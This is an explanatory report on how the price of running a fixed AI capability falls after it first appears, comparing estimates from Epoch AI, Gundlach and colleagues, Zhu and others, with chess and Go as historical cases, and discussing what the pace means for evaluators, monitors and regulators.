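# How the cost of running an AI capability falls after it first appears, and what that means for oversight

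## What it costs to run an AI capability

In December 2024, OpenAI's unreleased model o3-preview scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* puts the cost at roughly $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the same test for about $12 per puzzle.

Every use of an AI system takes computing power, which costs money. The cost of a given result is often high when a system first achieves it and then falls, sometimes very quickly. The speed of this fall affects who can use a new ability and when. It also matters for AI safety, because an ability that only a few organisations can afford may be easier to study and control than one that anyone can afford.

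### Training, inference and tokens

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of it. During training, the developer feeds the model data and adjusts its internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) until it performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer pays that once, but running the trained model to get an output, which is called inference, costs money every time.

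Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from a research group that tracks trends in AI, turns on this difference. More users make training cheaper per user but do nothing for the cost of inference. Suppose training costs $300 million. That comes to $3 per answer if the model gives 100 million answers, and to 3 cents if it gives 10 billion. An answer that takes 50 cents of computing takes 50 cents in both cases. (Real companies have a further large expense. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, ahead of both final training runs and serving customers.)

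Developers can trade off computation between training and inference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times more computation in training can cut the computation needed for inference about tenfold. This can be worthwhile for a model with many users.

Providers bill inference by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They charge one rate for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one for output tokens, which it writes. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to CloudZero, a firm that sells software for tracking computing bills. A task in which the model reads 200,000 tokens and writes 50,000 therefore costs $1.60 plus $2.00, or $3.60. This is the price per task, which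 the user pays whether or not the attempt succeeds. Rereading material that the model has already processed costs less. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic had cut that charge by 75% with the previous version. The cut helps most with AI agents, which work through many steps and repeatedly reread what they have done.

The number of tokens in a task can vary far more than the price of a token. Reasoning models write out long working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and the user pays for those tokens too. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons at greater length, used 138,000. Extra work often improves the result, but the cost rises steeply. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of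 puzzles, a program that made Gemini 3 Pro review and refine its attempts raised its score from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The gains flatten out as thinking time grows, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows by plotting each model's score against its cost per task. On easy puzzles there may be no gain. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 model used more tokens at its "high" setting than at "medium" to reach the same answers.

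The cost of running a model is only meaningful alongside how well the model has to perform. Researchers usually specify the required performance with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In ARC-AGI, for example, each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. A fixed capability is a stated level of performance on a stated task, such as 88% on ARC-AGI-1, which researchers hold constant while they track the price of reaching it. The frontier is the best performance any system has reached by a given date. Benchmarks are an imperfect stand-in for useful work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well on tests and less well in real conditions, so a low price for a benchmark score may overstate how cheap the real work has become.

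### A provider's cost and its price

A provider's cost is what it spends on chips, electricity and other inputs to produce an answer, while its price is what it charges the user. Most research on the subject uses prices because companies publish their prices but not their costs.

Company accounts give only a rough idea of the gap between price and cost. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, or about $1.82 of revenue for each dollar spent. The research firm Sacra calculates that this ratio fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of more expensive short-term computing power. Its best public model had the same token price in September as in June,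 so costs can change while prices stay the same. Sacra also warns that the expense covers more than serving customers, so nobody can calculate the profit on a single answer from these figures.

Prices are probably closer to running costs for open-weight models than for closed ones. A closed model runs only on servers its developer controls, and customers send their requests there. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. Many firms can then sell access to the same model, and Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, expect that competition to keep the markup small. They therefore treat open-weight prices as the better guide to technical progress. They also exclude models priced at zero, which they take to be promotions.

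OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so the cost of running it has to be estimated, and the estimates vary widely. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model with less computing power behind it, and it scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting. An early estimate for o3-preview was about $3,000 per puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, later used the price of OpenAI's most expensive model as a proxy and thought the cost might be nearer $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) says the cost fell roughly 390-fold over the year. The fall would be about 250-fold using the $3,000 estimate, or 2,500-fold using the $30,000 one. The drop was very large on any of these figures, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as exact as 390.

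### Two curves

The price of running a fixed capability falls, even while the price of running the newest and best system can rise. People often confuse the two. The prices in the table below are invented.

| Invented price of one attempt | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a known fault in a program | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| Write a small program from a description | no system can do it | $300 | $30 |
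| Rebuild a large program | no system can do it | no system can do it | $900 |
| Hardest task any system can do that year | $100 | $300 | $900 |

Each of the top three rows shows the price of one fixed capability, which falls tenfold a year. A customer who only needs the fault fixed therefore pays a hundredth as much in year 3 as in year 1. The bottom row shows the price at the frontier, which triples each year, so a customer who always wants the newest ability pays nine times as much in year 3 as in year 1.

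Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the annual factor, the number of times cheaper a fixed capability becomes in one year, is around 5 to 10 for language models. Yet the price of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The researchers explain how both can happen. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next small improvement in performance takes a hundred times more of it, the best available result costs ten times more than before.

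The price of a fixed capability falls partly because of cheaper hardware and competition. It also falls because of gains in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers get the same result with less computation, even on the same hardware. One way to do this is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model reproduces much of the larger one's ability and costs less to run.

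Anthropic's 2026 releases show both curves in a single product line. Claude Fable 5 came out in June at twice the token price of the company's Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5 Costs Double Opus But Stays Free Until June 22*. Anthropic pointed out that this was less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model with restricted access. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Claude Opus 5, released later in the year, as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. Token prices alone are a poor guide to either curve, because the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Fable 5.2 cut the token price by 20% in November, but in independent tests cited by CloudZero, a task at maximum effort cost about twice as much as with Fable 5.1. A year earlier, GPT-5.2's tokens cost 40% more than those of GPT-5.1, but OpenAI found on several tests that a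 given quality of work cost less because the model needed fewer tokens.

A dispute between the philosopher Toby Ord and Epoch AI depends on the same distinction. Ord argues that recent progress comes largely from letting models write at greater length, which adds a lasting cost to every use. Epoch AI accepts much of this, but objects that the models in one of Ord's cost comparisons were all at the frontier when they came out, so the comparison could not show how much cheaper each ability later became. Both can be right, because the added cost is temporary for users who can wait and lasts only for those who must always have the newest ability.

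### How long a capability stays expensive

The expensive period runs from the first demonstration of a capability until its price per task falls below a stated threshold. The term has no definite meaning without a threshold, because a student would find $500 far more expensive than a bank would.

If a capability's first price is P and falls by a constant factor f each year, the expensive period, meaning the time until the price reaches a threshold T, lasts log(P/T) / log(f) years. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, the first system able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model does so for $50,000. If the price fell tenfold per year, it would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. We can add three hypothetical buyers to this example. At that rate, a company with $20,000 budgeted for the job would wait about five months, a buyer who could hire a human programmer for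 $4,000 would wait about thirteen months for the system to become cheaper, and an individual who can spare $50 would wait three years. If the price fell fivefold per year instead, the waits would be about seven months, nineteen months, and four years and three months.

In this formula, a starting price that is wrong by a factor of ten, like the gap between the two early estimates for o3-preview, shifts the answer by one year if prices fall tenfold a year. An error in the annual factor scales the whole period up or down.

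Budgets do limit how much companies use AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described corporate America as entering "sticker shock" over AI bills, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far." A company's bill can grow even as each task gets cheaper, because the company may run more tasks. Chollet and colleagues think that many problems AI could already automate would cost more to automate than society is now willing to pay.

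Compared with a human wage, however, a new capability may not go through an expensive period at all. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 Thinking was its first model to perform at or above expert level on GDPval, a benchmark of well-specified office work from 44 occupations, and that it did the tasks for less than 1% of what the experts cost. This is a vendor's estimate, and OpenAI envisions the model working under human oversight, so the total cost should also include the checker's time. Even if checking multiplied the cost by twenty, the model would still have been cheaper than the expert at release.

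The price a buyer will accept also depends on how many times they need the result. A criminal group that wants one serious software flaw may accept a price that no business could pay ten thousand times a day.

### Who oversees AI, and why price matters to them

Evaluators test what AI systems can do and where they fail. They work in AI companies, government institutes, universities and independent groups, and they pay for inference like everyone else. At $4,500 per task, a single pass through the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks that ARC Prize uses to compare commercial models would cost $450,000. The ARC Prize leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. If a capability stays expensive for longer, evaluators have more time before it spreads, but those outside the companies may be unable to afford a proper test of it during that time.

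Monitors watch systems in use, for instance by looking for requests that suggest attempted fraud or hacking. While a capability is expensive, there are fewer uses to watch, and if the model is closed, they all pass through servers that the provider controls. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it after release, and people can run it where no provider sees their requests. Monitors therefore also care about the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it.

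Regulators have to decide when they know enough to set rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma", because rules that come too early may be useless or harmful, while waiting for firm evidence can leave people exposed. If a dangerous capability stays expensive for some years, regulators can gather evidence while few people have it. Some writers call the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, and argue that society can use it to prepare. But legislation is slow compared with the fall in prices. If a law took two years to pass, the $50,000 job in Epoch AI's example would cost $500 by the time the law came into force.

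## How the price of a task is measured, and how fast it has fallen for language models

If the price of the $50,000 job halved each year instead of falling tenfold, it would still be $12,500 after two years. Published estimates of the factor by which language model prices fall each year range from less than 2 to 900, so anyone planning around the period when a capability is still expensive needs to know where an estimate comes from. The estimates differ mainly because researchers count different things as the price, compare different models and cover different months.

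### Tokens, test runs and correct answers

The price per token at a given benchmark score is the easiest measure to track. A researcher picks a score, finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and compares the token prices. Providers publish these prices, so there is plenty of data. But a model with a low price per token may use so many tokens that the price of the whole task is still high.

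Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost around three times as much, but the total price of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months, a pace of about fivefold a year. A comparison of token prices alone would have missed this fall.

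Measuring the price of running a whole benchmark avoids this mistake, because that price is the number of tokens the model used multiplied by the price per token. The calculation requires records of token use, which are much scarcer than records of prices. It also gives a single average for easy and hard questions, and a hard question may cost many times that average.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, calculate what a user should expect to pay for one correct answer. If C is the expected price of an attempt at a problem and R is the probability that an attempt succeeds, then

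cost-of-pass = C / R

because a user needs 1/R attempts on average to get one success. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $5. One that costs $2 and succeeds 80% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $2.50, so it is the better buy despite its higher price. If a model never succeeds, R is zero and the cost-of-pass is infinite.

The formula applies to independent attempts at a single problem. Suppose a model always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half. Its overall success rate is 50%, but paying for a second attempt at a failed problem wastes money. The formula also leaves out the cost of checking which answer is correct. A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, so C/R is close to the full price, but a patient who gets several different diagnoses still has to pay a doctor to choose between them.

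### Epoch AI's study of token prices

In March 2025, Epoch AI published a study of token prices on six benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general knowledge (MMLU), PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond), mathematics (MATH-500 and MATH level 5), programming (HumanEval) and people's preferences between chatbots (Chatbot Arena).

Each time a model set a new record on a benchmark, the researchers took its score as a threshold and tracked the price of matching it. They went through later models in order of release and kept only those that reached the threshold at a lower price than any earlier model had. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price, which gives a constant factor by which the price fell each year. The factors ranged from 9 to 900, with a median of 50.

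The factor was 40 for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond. Epoch's table lists the six models used to calculate that figure, with prices that average input and output tokens at a three-to-one ratio.

| Model | Date | Score | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
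| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The actual price fell from $37.50 to $0.12 in 21 months, which is about 310-fold, or 27-fold per year. The fitted line starts higher, at $53, and ends lower, at $0.08, so it falls about 660-fold over the same months, or about 40-fold per year.

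The best-fitting straight line is steeper than a line drawn from the first point to the last because most of the fall came in the middle of the period. The price dropped 2.5-fold in the first eight months, then about 115-fold between November 2023 and May 2024, and then hardly at all. The figure of 27 better describes how much cheaper the result became. But both figures assume a steady decline, and an evaluator who had relied on either in late 2023 would have been badly surprised by the price the following spring. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* notes a similar break in MMLU prices around May 2024 and suggests that cheap open-weight models may have forced other companies to lower their prices.

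There are also reasons to doubt the threshold itself. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, not far below the 33% threshold. Epoch had no direct result for the original GPT-4 and assumed that it matched a slightly later version. Claude 3 Haiku scored exactly at the threshold, but the test's standard error is around three percentage points.

According to the fitted prices in Epoch's table, the slowest yearly price decline in the study, a factor of 9, was for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, which the researchers followed for a year and a half. The fastest, a factor of 900, was for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. It is based on four prices: $7.50 in May 2024, $6.00 in June, $2.19 in September and $0.12 in December. The price fell about 60-fold in those seven months. No price in the study fell 900-fold in a year, because that figure assumes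 the fitted pace would continue for twelve months.

### Pricing whole benchmark runs

Gundlach and colleagues reached their lower estimate, that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, by pricing whole benchmark runs. They collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. For each model, they multiplied the cheapest provider's prices by the number of tokens the model had used in Epoch AI's tests. The three benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs.

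To separate the effect of time from the effect of better scores, they fitted this equation:

log(price) = b0 + b1 × logit(score) + b2 × time + error

Here b1 measures how the price rises with the score, and b2 measures how the price changes over time at a fixed score. With time in years and natural logarithms, the annual factor is e^(−b2). The logit of a score s is log(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the step from 90% to 99% is slightly bigger than the step from 50% to 90%. The researchers chose it because scores cannot pass 100%, and a model near that limit needs far more computation for each further point.

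The main analysis excluded every model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a sensible buyer would not choose such a model.

| Benchmark | Annual factor, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Annual factor, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 |

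The result for SWE-bench Verified is very uncertain. It is based on 13 prices, compared with 53 for GPQA Diamond. A factor below 1 would mean that prices rose. The uncertainty is unfortunate because fixing software is the closest of the three benchmark tasks to work that people pay for.

How fast the price falls also depends heavily on the score. When Gundlach and colleagues split the GPQA Diamond results into score bands, the price fell by a factor of 1.7 a year in the lowest band and 31 in the highest. They suggest that different technical or economic forces may affect the more capable models. Timing may also matter, because no model could reach the highest band until recently and those prices come from the first months after the score became possible.

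They give three reasons for finding a smaller fall in price than Epoch did. They counted all the tokens a model used, which matters most for reasoning models because they produce long chains of thought. They covered a later period and so missed any unusually fast fall when the technology was new. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch.

The point about tokens is convincing, since Epoch left reasoning models out of its study. For the models it included, Epoch checked whether counting tokens would have changed its results. In the worst of six cases, the annual factor dropped from 400 to 200, still far above 10. The point about timing is weaker. When Epoch removed all data from before January 2024, its median factor rose from 50 to 200, so its fastest falls happened largely within the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied. The number of models probably explains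 more, because a trend through only four or six record-low prices can be extremely steep, while a regression over dozens of models evens out sudden drops.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the open-weight part of the smaller estimate to judge technical progress, but calls it "not an ideal estimate" because it covers only two benchmarks, a few open models and a short period.

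### What a correct answer costs

Erol and colleagues tracked the lowest cost-of-pass available from May 2024 to February 2025. It roughly halved every few months for complex mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues give the corresponding annual factors of decline as 24.5 for MATH-500 and 3.23 for the much harder AIME 2024.

The large gap between two mathematics tests may be partly due to how Erol and colleagues treat problems that no model can solve. They include a human expert as one of the options, assume that the expert is nearly always right, and use the expert's fee whenever hiring the expert is the cheapest way to get a correct answer. This keeps the average finite, but it can hide a fall in the price of AI. Suppose models solve 80% of problems for 10 cents each and an expert charges $15 for each of the rest. The average cost is $3.08 per problem. If the models become ten times cheaper,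 the average drops only to $3.01. If a new model instead solves half of the remaining problems, the average drops to about $1.59. On a hard test, the measure therefore mostly tracks how many problems AI can solve.

The figures for AIME 2024 fit this pattern. With GPT-4o and an expert available, a correct answer cost $14.01 on average, slightly less than the $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and cheaper model. With the reasoning model o3-mini in place of GPT-4o, the average was $2.03.

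Prices fell faster on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code, sees how well it worked and tries again. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the price of reaching a given score halved about every two months, a fall of about 64-fold per year. GPT-4, which dates from June 2023, cost about 60 cents per task, and Llama-3.3-70B matched its score for about a seventh of a cent.

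That annual factor depends heavily on how the line is fitted. Minimising errors in the price gives a halving time of 2.4 months, or an annual factor of 33, while minimising errors in the date gives 1.7 months, or a factor of 146. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises with a shorter record, the same choice changes the annual factor from about 31 to more than 3,000. The WeirdML prices also date from summer 2025, even for models released earlier. If an open-weight model's price had fallen since its release, the drop would appear to have happened sooner than it did.

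### From o3-preview to GPT-5.2 Pro

The price per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle fell from about $4,500 for o3-preview to about $12 for GPT-5.2 Pro a year later, a much steeper fall than most of these trends show. But this compares only two systems, and nobody knows the exact price for o3-preview. Estimates have to use another model's token price, and a token price ten times higher makes the estimate ten times higher for the same work.

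One reason to expect such a steep fall is that OpenAI ran o3-preview to demonstrate a high score, and no customer had to be willing to pay for it. The studies by Epoch AI and by Gundlach and colleagues use posted prices, so they exclude any change in price between a capability's first demonstration and its first sale. On ARC-AGI-1 that early drop may have been large, but its size is unknown because the o3 model that OpenAI sold in April 2025 did not reach the same score. The expensive period after a first demonstration could therefore be shorter than an annual factor based on commercial prices would suggest.

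### Estimates from the second half of 2026

Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that its first study was not ideal evidence, because it left out reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to developers training for the tests. Its newer study uses a different method, searching across models, reasoning settings and token limits for the cheapest way to reach a given score. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the price has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or by a factor of about 13 per year.

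*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises results from five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The price of a task fell by a factor of 16 to 19 per year in mathematics and 7 to 10 per year in the games. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, for about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. The price had fallen by a factor of about 725, or more than 80 per year.

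Roodman and Bye also found that the decline slows as a capability ages. The price falls by a factor of 75 a year at first, but only by a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

A slowing decline changes how long a capability stays expensive. If the rate of decline for the $50,000 job slowed steadily from 75 times a year to 4.7 over two years and then stayed there, the job would cost $500 after about 16 months, compared with about 22 months at a constant factor of 13 a year and about 33 months at 5.3. But reaching $5 would take about four years and two months, compared with three years and seven months at a constant 13. So if Roodman and Bye are right, large organisations get access sooner than the average rate suggests, while individuals with little money may wait longer. This calculation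 applies their averages to a single made-up job, and the price of a real one could change quite differently.

CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post from a scientific software company, puts the past year's fall in cost per task at about 30-fold, using data from Artificial Analysis. A company blog post deserves less weight than the Epoch study, but it also points to a fast decline.

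*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from 4,605 benchmark results. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, an annual factor of roughly 1.7. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scores, with and without some suspect benchmarks, give factors between 1.4 and 2.4. Zhu found no decline between January and July 2026.

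Epoch tracks the lowest price among models that can reach a given score, while Zhu's index, like the ones statisticians use for computers, covers prices across the whole range of models on sale. If ten companies sell the same ability for $10 and an eleventh starts selling it for $1, the lowest price falls by 90%, but the average falls by only about 8%. The lowest price is usually more important for oversight, because someone who wants to misuse a capability needs only one affordable model.

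That doesn't fully explain the gap. Zhu reports that even the lowest prices in his data fell more slowly than in the earlier studies. His main index also measures the price per token, so it misses savings like the one on FrontierMath. He could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen, but he measured token counts only once, in summer 2026, and applied them to all earlier months. His data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, and he accepts that this analysis can't test Epoch's result. The low price of GPT-5.6 Luna on GPQA Diamond is evidence that prices kept falling into mid-2026, at least for easier capabilities.

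### Whether benchmarks make the fall look too fast

All these curves depend on the assumption that a cheap new model can do the same things as an expensive old one with the same score. That may be wrong if the new model's developer trained it on the test questions or very similar ones. Epoch warned about this in its 2025 study and thought developers had become more likely to use knowledge of benchmarks in training since 2024. Training on the questions would exaggerate the fall in price, because the models trained this way tend to be the later and cheaper ones.

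Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks that his capability scale depends on and found that six had a pattern consistent with models having seen the questions. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models but greatly reduced the measured gaps between them. With two of his three methods, it also cut the yearly fall in the logarithm of the price by 0.40 and 0.51, which is large compared with his estimates of 0.51 to 0.89 using all the benchmarks. The third method showed a smaller change that could have been zero. Researchers can therefore agree on which model is better and still be far wrong about how fast prices are falling. These results don't prove that the models had seen the questions, and the correction can't simply be applied to Epoch's figure of 13 times a year.

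Small models can also have weaknesses that a single benchmark doesn't reveal. Epoch AI thinks that heavily distilled models tend to fail more easily on unfamiliar work, and that their benchmark scores make them look more capable than they are. Models below a certain size may also be unable to handle long and varied tasks well. *GPT-5.6 Luna* is a useful test of how evenly a cheap model catches up.

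*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares Luna with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship from eleven weeks earlier, whose tokens cost five times as much. Luna scored higher on 9 of 23 benchmarks and lower on the other 14. It did better on 7 of 10 tests of professional and multi-step work, but scored 41% to GPT-5.5's 81.5% on a test of recalling details from very long texts. The professional and multi-step tests alone would suggest that the flagship's ability had become five times cheaper in under three months, but a user with long documents would still need the flagship.

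Another objection is that researchers pick the cheapest model after the fact. In December 2024, Epoch's table put the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond at $0.12, using Phi 4. The cheapest model in the table that then matched GPT-4 on MMLU was Gemini 1.5 Pro, at $2.19. A buyer who needed both science and general knowledge therefore had to pay about 18 times the GPQA price. Random variation in test scores can also lower the measured price, because a cheap model that passes the threshold by luck still sets a new low. Gundlach and colleagues' results for all models, which avoid most of this selection, show a slower price decline on every benchmark.

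Prices could also be falling because investors are covering AI companies' losses. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article raised this objection and expected the price curve to be much flatter if it included those losses. Open-weight models offer a partial check, since the many firms that sell access to them have less reason to sell at a loss. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 4.6 a year for open-weight models, close to the 5.3 for all models. On the mock AIME, the factors were 4.7 for open-weight models and 11.7 for all models, so subsidies or shrinking profit margins could explain more of the decline there, although the confidence intervals overlap. Epoch looked for shrinking margins in its 2025 study and found no clear evidence of them.

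A subsidised price is as good as any other for judging who can use a capability now. It is less reliable for predicting who will be able to use it next year, because a company can stop paying the subsidy. Savings from using fewer tokens, such as GPT-5.2's on FrontierMath, don't depend on investors in the same way.

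## How costs fell for chess, Go and image recognition

Language models have had posted prices for only a few years, but the records for chess, Go and image recognition go back further. In all three, a result that was once a research landmark later ran on equipment that ordinary people own. The cost of a given result also fell in each, mostly by a factor of two or three a year, compared with the 5 to 10 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for language models.

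### Working out a cost without a price

Nobody sold moves by the chess computer Deep Blue or the Go program AlphaGo, so there is no price to follow. Researchers have to rebuild the cost from the hardware a system ran on and the time it took over each move or image. If the hardware costs H dollars an hour and one result takes t seconds, then

cost per result = H × t / 3600

Yun and Gu, writing for Alibaba Cloud, report that in December 2018 the company rented out one type of machine for as little as 7.015 yuan (about a dollar) an hour, and that the machine could label a photograph in 4.218 milliseconds. At that rate, labeling 10,000 photographs cost about 1.2 cents.

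Many older machines had no hourly price. IBM never rented out Deep Blue, and dismantled it after its most famous match. Researchers can instead count the computation behind each result, such as the positions a chess program searches or the arithmetic operations needed to label an image, and note what kind of machine the result required. Counting operations doesn't capture hardware improvements. The kind of machine gives only a rough idea of cost, because a home computer of 2006 was far more powerful than one of 1997 at a similar price.

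### Chess

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½. IBM had built it for this purpose, with 30 general-purpose processors and 480 special chess chips in two cabinets, and it could search about 200 million positions per second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress, points out that winning the match doesn't prove Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. It is therefore safer to say that Deep Blue played at Kasparov's level than to call it superhuman.

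In *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, Hsu (1999) expected the cost to fall a long way. Each of the chips he designed for Deep Blue searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. He thought a new version could search about 30 million, which might be enough for a desktop computer or even a laptop to beat the world champion.

Home computers reached that level without a special chip. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. On its list, Shredder 9 had passed the best human players by 2005, running on an ordinary 1.2 GHz processor. In November 2006, Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4 points to 2 on a computer with a dual-core Intel processor. Deep Fritz searched 8 million positions per second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed.

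Phones followed in 2009, when Pocket Fritz 4, running on an HTC handset, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9½ points from 10 games. It searched fewer than 20,000 positions per second. A player of Kasparov's strength would have scored about the same, but the field was much weaker than Kasparov, so the result is less convincing than a match against a champion.

Even people who followed computing closely didn't see how far this would go. Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers* revisits the blogger's 2006 prediction that better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to bring meaningful gains in chess. The blogger later called it "totally completely wrong".

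Deep Fritz won while searching far fewer positions per second than Deep Blue, which suggests that much of the progress came from better software. Three posts on the forum LessWrong tested this by separating the effect of software from that of hardware. They measure playing strength in Elo points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the available points. Kasparov was rated about 2,850.

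*Measuring hardware overhang*, from August 2020, used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess engines of the previous few years, in 10,000 matches against older engines and slowed-down copies of itself. The results suggested that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a 486 processor, a home computer chip from 1994. A follow-up in July 2021, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, replaced a general index of processor speed with Stockfish's measured speed on old machines, which moved the date to 1997. The engines available at the time did not play that well on home computers until about 2006, so for roughly nine years home computers were powerful enough to play at Kasparov's level but lacked the software to do it.

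These dates are approximate. According to the follow-up, its match between speed and year could be off by a factor of a few for machines from before 2000. Old computers also had little memory, a limit the experiments did not fully reproduce.

In the same experiment, the computation needed depended strongly on the level of play. With 17.5 million positions per move, Stockfish 8 had a rating of 3,302. Halving the number of positions lowered its rating by only 14 points, but near the bottom of the range, going from 8,500 positions to 4,300 lowered it by 335. A rating about 100 points below the top required a sixteenth of the computation. Language models show a similar pattern on the ARC-AGI puzzles, where the last few points of performance are by far the most expensive.

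*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, also from July 2021, ran the test the other way round. The first attempt set a current Stockfish against Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so there was no way to tell how much better it was. A more useful comparison, between the Stockfish versions of 2013 and 2021, found that the older version needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, the speed of a good home processor costing under $1,000 rose from 10 million to 78 million positions per second.

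Together, the two gains cut the cost of a given strength of play about 250-fold in eight years, which is equivalent to halving it every year. Software contributed a factor of about 1.5 a year and hardware about 1.3. The test games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the result might differ for slower games.

The gains from software and hardware are also less separate than they appear in these figures, because some software only works well on newer machines. Leela Chess Zero, an engine based on a neural network, needs about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a Pentium from the 1990s. A large enough network would not fit in an old machine's memory.

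### Go

Go has far more possible moves than chess, and computers took almost twenty years longer to beat the best players. In October 2015, AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui. It ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), which are well suited to neural networks. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, using 48 of Google's own AI chips (TPUs). AlphaGo Zero, which followed in October 2017, ran on four TPUs in a single machine and won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

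The number of TPUs fell to a twelfth in 19 months while the play improved. The number of chips is a crude measure of cost, though, because newer chips do more work than older ones.

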